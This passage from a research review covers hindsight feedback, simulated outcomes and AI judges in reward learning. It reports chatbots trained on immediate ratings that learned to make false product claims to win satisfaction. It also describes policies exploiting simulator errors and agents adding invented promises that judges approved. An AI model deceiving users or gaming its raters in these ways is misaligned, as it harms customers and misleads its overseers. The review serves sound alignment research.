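Liang and colleagues score a purchase at 1 if the product has the required feature and −1 if it lacks it. Buying nothing scores 0. When the customer also wants a low price, the score for a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

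Suppose the customer gives the false claim a 90% chance of being true. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these preferences between the two chatbots:

| | False claim, customer buys | Honest answer, customer buys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0 |
| Share of raters who prefer it at once | 69% | 31% |
| Hindsight value | −1 | 0 |
| Share of raters who prefer it after the outcome | 27% | 73% |

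A reward model fitted to the immediate answers scores the false claim 0.8 points higher than the honest one, while a model fitted to the later answers scores the false claim 1 point lower.

### The shopping experiments

In the main experiments, a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer in place of human raters. It questioned the chatbot, chose a product or none, and judged which of two shops had given better service. It could learn about a product's features only by asking. Under immediate feedback, it compared the shops without seeing how the purchase had turned out, while under hindsight feedback it was shown the outcome first. Each chatbot was a smaller language model trained on 10,000 of these preferences and tested on 1,200 new scenarios.

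The first version of *RLHS* reports results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, under two training methods, DPO and PPO. Unlike DPO, PPO fits a separate reward model and uses it to score new responses that the chatbot generates. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
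| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Complete hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet their satisfaction averaged about 4.9 on the original five-point scale under immediate feedback, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 under hindsight.

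With partial hindsight, the customer receives limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product they bought has the required feature. Complete hindsight gives them all the information about the outcome, but it added only 0.05 or 0.06 to true utility. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine, and the customer bought it. The customer has no complaint because the racks adjust, but the purchase scores only 770/950 = 0.81. This is partial observability again, because the outcome shown to the customer leaves out the cheaper machine.

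The television's resolution was also already set when the customer gave the rating. A rater who saw the product list at the end of the conversation would have caught the false claim without waiting for the delivery. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for showing raters the facts that advice depends on, but weaker evidence about outcomes that nobody could know yet. Advice on which course to take is often a better test of such outcomes, because nobody knows at the time of the rating whether the student will finish the course.

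In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues add simulated restaurant recommendations and online course advice, and report that hindsight feedback substantially improved alignment across the three settings. The effects extended beyond the training task to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training on immediate feedback about shopping made the chatbots less accurate on this test, while training on hindsight feedback made them more accurate.

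### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with ten people per chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

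| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings barely distinguish a chatbot that left people worse off from one that helped them. A designer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. (The paper calls the return rate "regret", which is unrelated to the regret measure in the clip-length experiments.)

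The team generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so people in the same scenario who asked the same question got the same answer. The reported p-values, as low as 4 × 10⁻⁹, come from comparing people, but the study sampled the chatbots' behaviour in only ten situations. Across those ten, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback made false claims at a rate of 80%, and the other made none. The gap is wide enough that its direction is hardly in doubt, but its size could differ a good deal in other scenarios.

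These people evaluated the chatbots but did not supply the training labels. To check the simulated customer, the team had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority chose the same shop as the model in all ten. This is encouraging, but it is also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%.

### When the simulation is wrong

In the shopping task, the outcome came from the true product data. For most advice, somebody would have to simulate it, and the simulation would contain errors. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm than a rater's mistaken expectations, because the simulation's errors do not depend on what the chatbot said.

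Suppose a simulator wrongly reports whether a product is suitable 20% of the time, at random. An unsuitable purchase then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 instead of −1, and a suitable one averages 0.6 instead of 1. Buying nothing still scores 0. The gaps between these scores are smaller than without errors, but their order is correct, as it is for any error rate below 50%. A false claim gains nothing, whereas it had a value of 0.8 under immediate feedback.

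Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can exploit them, even though it cannot change them. If the simulator always mistakes televisions labelled "Ultra HD" for 8K models, the policy gets 1 point each time it steers a customer who needs 8K to an "Ultra HD" set, so training will favour doing this. Hiding the conversation from the simulator does not prevent it.

The risk grows when the adviser and the simulator share the same errors. In Liang and colleagues' argument, the simulated outcomes can come from the adviser's own world model. That should discourage the adviser from telling customers things that contradict this model. It doesn't correct errors in the model itself, since the simulated outcomes will match them.

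Simulators built on several different models offer some protection. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) simulates a user with such an ensemble and has judges compare the simulated behaviour with what the real user did in a recorded conversation. Comparing against real behaviour could expose errors peculiar to one model and errors that all the models share, provided the recorded cases include them.

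A policy can also influence the simulation directly. In the shopping task, the simulator only needs the product the customer bought, so its prompt can easily leave out the conversation. But if the chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord and the simulator has to predict the landlord's reply, the prompt must include the letter, which the policy wrote. Training can then favour any wording that makes the simulator predict a friendly reply.

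The simulation may also stop too soon. Suppose it shows N further steps accurately, γ is the discount factor, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Liang and colleagues prove that the error in comparing two policies is then at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 when N = 0 (standard RLHF), 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. It shrinks this fast only because γ = 0.9 discounts later rewards heavily; with γ = 0.99, it is still about 120 after fifty steps. Customers may care as much about a fault in the second year as in the first, but the policy will learn nothing about second-year faults from a simulation of the first month.

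### Judging a decision by its luck

Knowing the outcome can also make judgements worse. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to 20 people. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, though 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision higher when told that the man had survived than when told that he had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. This is called outcome bias.

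Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again. Each participant saw only one version of the outcome, so the effect does not depend on comparing good and bad results side by side. This design is closer to a rater's situation, because a rater normally learns only how a piece of advice actually turned out.

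Experienced evaluators make the same mistake. Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the goalpost, which go in or bounce out largely by luck. Players whose shots went in received better match ratings than players whose similar shots bounced out, and luck also influenced managers' decisions.

The shopping task could not have revealed outcome bias, because it left nothing to luck once the customer had chosen a product. An outcome improves a label when it reveals something the adviser knew or could have found out, such as a television's resolution, but makes the label worse when the adviser described the risks correctly and the outcome shows only luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on how to assess decisions, accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision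 maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) similarly argues that an agent trained only on results gets the same reinforcement for a lucky success as for a competent one.

Knox and colleagues' regret measure avoids this problem by scoring expected results, but calculating it requires knowing how likely each result is. Simulation is one way to estimate this.

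### Averaging over simulated outcomes

Suppose one adviser tells travellers to skip insurance and another tells them to buy it. Skipping it saves 1 point on 95% of trips and loses 40 points on the other 5%, so its expected value is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05. Buying it always scores 0. Raters see how each piece of advice turned out, and their preferences between the two follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They value every outcome correctly and have no outcome bias.

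| Simulated trips averaged for each comparison | Share preferring "skip it" | Fitted difference, "skip it" minus "buy it" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 37% | −0.54 |
| 100 | 29% | −0.89 |
| Unlimited | 26% | −1.05 |

With one trip per comparison, the reward model learns to favour the bad advice to skip insurance, and more comparisons of the same kind strengthen that preference. Skipping insurance often turns out slightly better, and the rare trip where it turns out worse counts as only one lost comparison, however large the loss. Averaging across many labels therefore can't replace averaging over possible trips before each label. This matters for hindsight simulation because the hindsight value is an average over possible states, but training approximates it by sampling one state at a time.

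Asking raters for scores instead of comparisons would solve the problem if they could express a loss of 40 points. But on a five-star scale, uninsured travellers who give 5 stars when nothing goes wrong and 1 star after a disaster will average 4.8. If insured travellers give 4, the bad advice still scores higher.

Showing the whole range of outcomes should also reduce outcome bias, since no single result stands out as what "really" happened. But the simulated frequencies have to be accurate. If the simulator uses a 1% chance of disaster instead of 5%, skipping insurance appears to be worth 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59, and running more trips won't correct the error. Small samples can mislead too, because at the true 5% rate, 36% of sets of 20 trips contain no disaster. Few raters would read a hundred outcomes for each answer, so a designer could instead ask them how good or bad each kind of outcome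 is, and have the program combine their answers with the simulated frequencies.

### Later ratings from real users

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, supports the worry about immediate ratings. It reports that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so models trained to predict a thumbs-up favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The developers judged these models unfit for training the chatbot directly and used their predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

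Politeness causes similar trouble in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), where a small model learned from simulated users' reactions. In one case, a user asked for loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly and left, and the system recorded a success. In three of five runs, one to three such mistakes on the first night ruined the model, which scored 0 to 3 on its exam the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the model's average of 62 when an oracle judged each attempt.

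Real people's ratings of advice also change after they have had time to use it. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), participants rated how strongly they would recommend the help they had received in setting a goal. An AI chatbot scored 0.86 standard deviations above the control condition straight after the session, but only 0.32 above it two weeks later. Enthusiasm may fade whatever the quality of the help, but training on the first ratings would have overstated the chatbot's advantage.

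In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension that prompted them to rate their everyday conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. When an email on a related topic later arrived, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them for a new rating. Over two weeks it collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first and second rating.

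| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most revisions were unfavourable, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. Five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time. An email also indicates only that something may have happened. One participant said that the repeated questions had themselves made them more critical of flattering answers.

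The interviews illustrate what a delay can add. One participant was "100%" sure of a chatbot's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues. A colleague then pointed out that the policy had been repealed. That outcome exposed an error the chatbot could have avoided, so the participant's lower rating was deserved. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that other rating changes might reflect changed expectations or hindsight bias, the feeling that a result was predictable once it is known. They did not measure how well the advice worked or train a model on either set of ratings.

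Agents can also learn from real outcomes without any human rating. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events to AI agents, which make commitments that are later settled by what actually happened. One method adds the results to the agent's memory after each simulated day. Another starts three agents at once, follows whichever has done best so far, and drops weaker ones on day 2 and day 7 to save money. If the three are equally skilled, the one leading on day 2 had a better first day by chance.

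## Do AI judges depend on presentation too?

A language model can read an agent's whole record and score every step once the results are known, far more cheaply than human raters could. Models used this way, called AI judges, now supply many of the judgements that developers use to test and train agents. But a developer still chooses what the judge receives. An agent working on a computer produces screenshots, a list of actions, written reasoning, tool outputs and a final message to the user. The judge may receive all or only some of these, for the whole task or just part of it.

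### What judges receive

*CUARewardBench* (2025) tests judges of computer-using agents, which operate desktop software by clicking and typing. The judges received the task and the screenshots from runs of fewer than 25 steps and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Human annotators had marked 139 of the 272 runs as successes. The best single model, GLM-4.5V, agreed with the annotators on 82% of runs with one prompt and 80% with a stricter one.

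Only one of the 53 errors analysed for GLM-4.5V came from missing information. The agent had correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size, so the judge could not verify it. In 16 cases the model misread a screenshot, for example by missing that the agent's strikethrough left out the last few characters of a line. In 9 it misjudged which action the agent had taken, because screenshots show the screen before and after a click but not the click itself. According to *CUARewardBench*, marking the position of each click greatly reduces these errors, much as white lines helped raters judge depth in OpenAI's grasping task. The remaining errors came from faulty reasoning (19) or a lack of knowledge about the software (8).

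Missing information matters more when the screen shows little of the result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an AI judge that selected screenshots to inspect agreed with people on 95 of 120 runs, while a program that read the application's stored data agreed on 113. The gap was wider for applications that relied heavily on a text terminal, where the screen shows only the last few lines. The judge and the program differed in more than their input, so some of the gap may have other causes.

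*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three web-agent judges that receive different inputs. All three use GPT-5.2, and the error rates below come from 140 runs.

| Judge | Screenshots | List of actions | Final message | Failures approved | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 | No | Yes | 10% | 44% |
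| WebJudge | Those most relevant to the task | Yes | No | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each requirement | Yes | Yes | 1% | 32% |

Rosset and colleagues, who built the Universal Verifier, credit its advantage to how it selects screenshots. But they also attribute about half of its improvement during development to better scoring criteria, so screenshot selection cannot explain the whole advantage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the final message, which WebJudge leaves out because agents sometimes make false claims in it.

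### A judge that reads only the reply

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) isolated that effect with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of these runs. Of the 300 faults, 200 left the agent's final reply unchanged. One example was refunding the correct amount without the required eligibility check.

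A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell such a faulty run from the correct original, because the text is identical. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the two trajectories produce the same display. Counting only the detected faults would hide this problem. A model with 14 billion parameters flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds.

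Mohammadi then varied what the judge read and what it was asked to check. The last column gives the share of faulty runs the judge flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged, so 0 means no detection and 1 means perfect detection.

| What the judge read | What it was asked to check | Detection of faults that left the reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only | The reply | 0 |
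| Reply only | Every step | 0 |
| All steps | The reply | 0.69 |
| All steps | Every step | 1.00 |

The judge detected these faults only when it could see the steps, and it detected all of them only with the right instruction. But seeing the steps did not make it check the reply. In another set of runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise to its message, using one of four wordings. The judge that was told to check every step flagged one wording all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. It approved a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although there was no subscription in the record.

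These figures come from one model at one simulated desk, and they depend on the software that runs the model. After an update to that software, the reply-only judge's flag rate fell by as much as 54 percentage points for one type of fault, although its input had not changed.

### Showing the judge what happened next

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied how much of an agent's record six AI judges could read. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents type commands such as "open microwave". The judges scored each action from 0 to 1 for whether it helped achieve the goal. At first they could read the record only up to that action. The team then added the action's immediate result, then 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the remaining record.

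For each amount of context, the team ranked the actions in a run by score and measured how far each had moved from its original rank. One judge, a commercial model called JEV, moved actions by an average of 1.95 positions when given the immediate result and 3.30 when given the full record. The 167 runs contained about 17 actions each, and randomly shuffling 17 actions would move them by about 5.6 positions on average. The later record therefore changed JEV's ranking a great deal, though not necessarily for the better.

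For example, in one run the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug in the cabinet first, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back.

| Action | Up to the action | With its result | 25% of the rest | 50% | 75% | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
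| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

JEV scored opening the microwave at 0.18 when the record stopped before the agent heated the mug and the step still looked like a detour. The score rose to 0.66 once the record showed the heating, and to 0.76 with the full record. But even with the full record, JEV wrongly scored putting the cold mug away, a mistake the agent had to undo, higher than going to the microwave.

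The runs in this test had ended in success, so a judge with something like people's outcome bias might have scored every action higher. But the second look around the room stayed at about 0.23, so a general rise cannot explain the pattern. A visible ending can still hide most of the difference between actions, depending on what the judge is asked. On another 462 runs, JEV read the full record and judged whether each action had helped. Actions that completed part of the task scored 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when JEV was asked whether the task would succeed after each action, because the record already showed the outcome, which was the same for every action in a run.

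*CUARewardBench* also compares judgements of single steps with and without the record of later steps. With the complete record, the share of bad steps that GLM-4.5V caught rose from 45% to 68%, but the share of good steps it rejected also rose, from 11% to 34%. Four of the six models tested both ways caught fewer bad steps with the complete record. The prompts also differed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of context, but they give little reason to expect a complete record always helps.

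### From the judge's scores to a trained policy

Liu and colleagues also used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary training rewarded every action in a run according to whether the run succeeded. The team added a second term for each action:

training signal = signal from the outcome + 0.5 × (JEV's score − average score for runs of the same task).

They trained a policy for each combination of what JEV read and what it was asked, in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows how often the policies completed their tasks.

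| What JEV read | What it was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV | | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Full record | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Full record | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In ALFWorld, giving JEV the full record raised the policy's success rate by 4.6 points with one question and lowered it by 9.7 points with the other. In WebShop, the full record helped with both questions, though barely when the question was about success. This is unusually direct evidence that presentation can change trained behaviour, because the judge, the tasks and the starting policy stayed the same.

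The uninformative scores explain why the question about success added little in ALFWorld when JEV read the full record, but not why the policy did worse than one trained without JEV. Chance may have played a part, since the table reports one trained policy per combination, evaluated three times. The figures without JEV also come from an earlier paper. The study used JEV's scores directly, so it did not test how presentation affects a reward model fitted to preference labels.

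JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. A judge that is given a run's outcome can apparently train a policy that outperforms the judge.

### One frame or twenty-six

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of products in use rather than of coding agents at work. Two coding agents each built a website or game from the same request, and the person who made the request tried both and voted for one. A separate AI agent, the tester, then operated each product while software recorded the screen. Agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the product the person voted for, and guessing would give 50%.

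The team trained reward models on such votes, using recordings but no code, and tested them on 3,327 pairs of games. Each model received a different number of frames from the start of the recording.

| Frames | Time covered | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A still picture | 64.37% |
| 4 | 0.6 seconds | 67.84% |
| 26 | 5 seconds | 69.29% |

About 70% of the improvement came with the first four frames, averaged over ten training runs per version. But the voters had seen much more than any of the reward models received. In the team's main dataset, people spent an average of 230 seconds with the two products before voting.

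Recordings also included text describing the tester's actions and reasoning. Adding this text made almost no difference for reward models that could read the code. Agreement was 68.62% with code alone and 68.66% with code and text. Adding video instead of text raised agreement to 70.21%.

The judges' agreement with votes did depend on who operated the product. One reward model, trained on recordings by a tester that responded to what it saw, agreed with 70.07% of votes on similar recordings but only 67.29% on recordings of random clicking. A model trained on random clicking improved from 67.95% to 68.85% when it was given the responsive tester's recordings. Among reward models for games, switching to recordings by a weaker tester lowered agreement by about 3 points. A judge cannot mark a game down for a broken part that the tester never reaches, just as a rater cannot see what happens behind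 the camera.

Chi and colleagues then used two of their reward models, one trained on code and the other on recordings, each to train a policy that builds websites. The policy trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the policy trained with code. Chi and colleagues report that overall quality was comparable. Reward models given only code tend to score longer programs higher, which probably explains the difference in length. This experiment changed the reward model's input, not what the human voters saw, and each policy came from a single training run.

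### When more information does not help

Chi and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models as judges without training them on human votes. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of votes when it had only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with a recording added. Screenshots and recordings did not significantly improve GPT 5.6 Luna's agreement with the votes. The team suspects that this model relies mainly on code and makes poor use of pictures.

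Adding a recording can also displace some of the code. The trained reward models accepted at most 32,768 tokens per website. About 10% of inputs reached this limit with code alone, but nearly 60% did with recordings. The software kept the pictures whole, so the reward model sometimes received less code.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which tests judges of agents that call software tools. The judges received complete text records, including the tool descriptions, the conversation, and the agent's reasoning, calls and results. They chose the better of two records in 1,171 pairs, many of which the team had built so that the worse record looked plausible. Even with the full records, the best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly only 70% of the time on average. AI models supplied the reference answers, and people audited 291 pairs.

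Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that read both records together declined the most, probably because they had twice as much text to handle. Few pairs can have been that long, however, since even in the category with the longest records the average was about 6,500 tokens per record. Accuracy also did not fall steadily with the number of turns in the conversation:

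| Turns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 58.5% |
| 6–15 | 60.2% |
| 16–20 | 68.3% |
| 21–30 | 61.0% |
| 31 or more | 57.5% |

Short and long records involved different kinds of task. Many of the shortest tested whether the agent recognised that no tool could help, which the judges found hard to assess. These results show that long records can be difficult to judge, but a fair test of length would compare the same records at full length and shortened.

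Selecting the relevant evidence first can bring an AI judge's verdicts much closer to people's. In *EVIDENT* (2026), one judge's agreement with people on the same runs rose from 58 to 72% when it read the screenshots directly to between 89 and 97% when it received evidence already extracted from them. The improvement held for both short and long runs. As with any summary, though, the judge cannot recover what the extraction step missed or misread.

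Changing the format may affect how often a judge reaches a decision more than how often it is right. *VeriCUA* (2026) is a judge that can decline to decide, which is scored as a verdict that the agent failed. On a set of web tasks, its overall accuracy was 80% both with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus accessibility trees, which list a page's buttons and text fields in words. But it decided only 33% of cases with screenshots alone, compared with 75% with both. An agent trained on the screenshot-only verdicts would get no credit for good work that the judge couldn't confirm from the screenshots.

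How much screenshots help the judge also depends on the task. In *RiOSWorld* (2025), which tests whether computer-using agents take risks, removing screenshots from the judge's input generally made little difference. The exceptions were tasks involving office software and user accounts, where the judge needed to see what the agent was clicking or typing.

### Order, wording and effort

Like people, AI judges can favour an item because of its position. Chi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had judges compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picks the first item therefore scores exactly 50%, but the average does not show how often a verdict changed with the order. In a 2023 test by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs of similar answers, though this is weak evidence about current models. It is easier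 to repeat a comparison in the other order with a model than with a person, because a person may remember their first answer.

The wording of the question can change which errors a judge makes without changing its accuracy much. With the more lenient prompt in *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V approved 93% of successful runs and 29% of failed ones. With the stricter prompt, it approved 77% and 17%. Slow motion had a similar effect on the football referees, replacing lenient mistakes with harsh ones.

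*BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer trajectories among the known biases of AI judges, even when the extra steps add nothing. Wang and colleagues found that in tasks where the agent could answer directly, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls, so a policy trained on their verdicts could learn to make such calls. People may also reward visible effort, but they tend to neglect how long an episode lasted, so the preference for length may be stronger in AI judges.

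Endings may also affect people and AI judges differently. Some psychological research suggests that people give extra weight to the end of an experience. In Plan-RewardBench, AI judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long record if the earlier turns had gone well. None of these studies gave people and models the same records in the same set of presentations, so such comparisons are tentative.

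Fluent writing does not always mislead AI judges. *AgentVidBench* (2026) tested an AI judge that scores how agents answer questions about videos. For 50 questions, the researchers wrote confident accounts that reached the correct answer without examining the video. These scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for genuine records. Removing the evidence for one required finding from a record lowered its score by 0.41. The judge had a list of the findings to look for, which probably made it harder to mislead than the hurried human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

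An AI judge's report can also become part of what people see. Rosset and colleagues first had annotators judge web agents on their own, then showed them the Universal Verifier's verdict and scores. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgements about whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after seeing a fault in the report that they had missed. This suggests the report helped, but annotators agreeing with the verifier after reading its report is weaker evidence that it was right than if they had agreed independently.

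## How can a presentation effect be measured and reduced?

A developer can test how an AI judge depends on its input by rerunning the judge on the same records with something added or removed. People are harder to test, because they sometimes change their answers even when the display stays the same. The robot study by de Heuvel and colleagues could not separate this inconsistency from the effect of the view, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same view. Repeating some pairs in the same view would have made it possible to separate the two.

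### Repeating pairs within and across views

Suppose a team wants to compare showing clips from above with showing them from the side. Each rater judges every pair of clips four times, twice in each view, with other pairs in between. The team calculates how often raters agree with themselves within a view and across views. If the rates are 80% and 69%, about 11 percentage points of disagreement are due to the view. If the rate within a view is also only 69%, there is no sign of an effect. The same test works for playback speed, clip length or the wording of the question.

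The gap between the two rates has a simple meaning. Let p be a rater's chance of choosing clip A from above and q the chance of choosing it from the side. If each answer is an independent draw, then

average agreement within views − agreement across views = (p − q)².

Because the shift is squared, small shifts almost disappear:

| Agreement within views | Agreement across views | Gap | Typical shift in the chance of choosing a clip |
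|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69% | 11 points | 33 points |
| 74% | 69% | 5 points | 22 points |
| 70% | 69% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 69% | 69% | 0 | 0 |

The number of raters determines how small a gap the test can detect. Suppose 31 people take part, as in the robot study, and the gap varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 10/√31 = 1.8 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power), the true gap must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 5 points. With 25 pairs per person, chance alone would contribute roughly 3 to 9 points to the standard deviation, so assuming 10 is plausible but not cautious.

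A test of this size would miss a view that shifted every answer by 10 points in the same direction. Such a shift matters because training can exploit it. To detect it, the team should choose a feature in advance, such as which path is straighter, and compare how often raters choose that path in each view. If the same 31 people each gave 50 answers per view, this comparison could detect a shift of about 5 points, provided the view affects them all in much the same way.

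Raters who remember their first answer will tend to give it again. If repeats in the same view come sooner than repeats in the other view, memory will look like an effect of the view, so the delay should be the same for both. The software should also randomise which clip comes first in the same way for both kinds of repeat.

Several recent studies have asked raters the same question more than once without changing the presentation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and saw the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. People can therefore change their answers under an unchanged presentation about as often as de Heuvel's participants did between views.

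Consistency depends on the task, however, so a team cannot rely on a figure from another study. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pairs in reversed order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points.

A study can check raters' consistency by repeating only a few items. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about robot actions, repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gave more weight to consistent participants. Weighting by consistency reduces noise, but it can also change whose values count, since the more consistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' data were also harsher.

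### A reward term for the view

Once a team has labels from two views, it can add the effect of the view to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let v be 0 for the reference view and 1 for the other. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of

R(A) − R(B) + v × (b(A) − b(B)),

where R is the reward and b is the amount that the second view adds to a clip's apparent value. The algorithm fits both, and the policy trains on R alone.

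Suppose people in VR choose a straight path over a detour half the time, while people watching from above choose it 60% of the time. The fitted difference in R is 0, and the difference in b is 0.4. Without b, combining equal numbers of labels from the two views would give 55% for the straight path and a false reward difference of 0.2.

This works only if the team assigns views independently of behaviour. If raters see straight paths and detours only from above, the 60% could mean that R differs by 0.4 and b by 0, or the reverse, and more labels would not distinguish the two. The same problem arises if a team changes the camera halfway through training, because early behaviour then appears in one view and later behaviour in the other. The software should choose the view at random for each pair and show both clips in it.

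A constant would not work in place of b, because it would cancel when both clips appear in the same view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can fit a constant because each of its pairs compares a response written with the user's stored memories against one written without them, so the constant measures a general preference for one kind over the other. A constant would also work for clips if every pair showed one clip from above and the other from the side.

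Estimating b takes many labels. Detecting a difference of 0.4 between two kinds of behaviour with 80% power requires about 400 comparisons of the two in each view, even if all the answers are independent. With a limited budget, b should therefore be a function of a few features, such as path length and distance from the person, rather than a second large neural network. The statistics are standard, but nobody appears to have tested whether this correction improves a policy trained from clips.

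The extra term measures how two views differ, not which is more accurate, so researchers still have to justify their choice of reference view. Modelling raters' beliefs goes further by estimating what they thought had happened, but it requires knowing those beliefs.

### Errors that every view shares

Suppose two cameras film the forceful gait from the earlier example, and neither shows the strain on the motors. Raters overestimate the gait by 3 points in both views. Each rater's scores are consistent within and across views, and the fitted view term is 0. In Lang and colleagues' theory, both views leave the rater with the same mistaken belief, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

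Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem with the meaning of words. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give the same answers every time, even if the designer meant "emotionally supportive". This rater would score as highly reliable on a test that repeats questions.

Some labels therefore have to be based on fuller evidence or measured outcomes. A simulator can measure the torques in a robot's joints, and a complete set of tests can check a coding agent's program. For advice, the evidence may only be available later, through hindsight feedback.

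Wen and colleagues had to measure correctness separately from approval to show that approval had risen without a matching improvement in the work. They took most of their test questions from those the model got right both before and after training, or wrong both times. They added 50 where its correctness had changed, then weighted the results to represent the full set. They also removed evaluators who blindly agreed with the model, so less careful raters might approve even more wrong answers.

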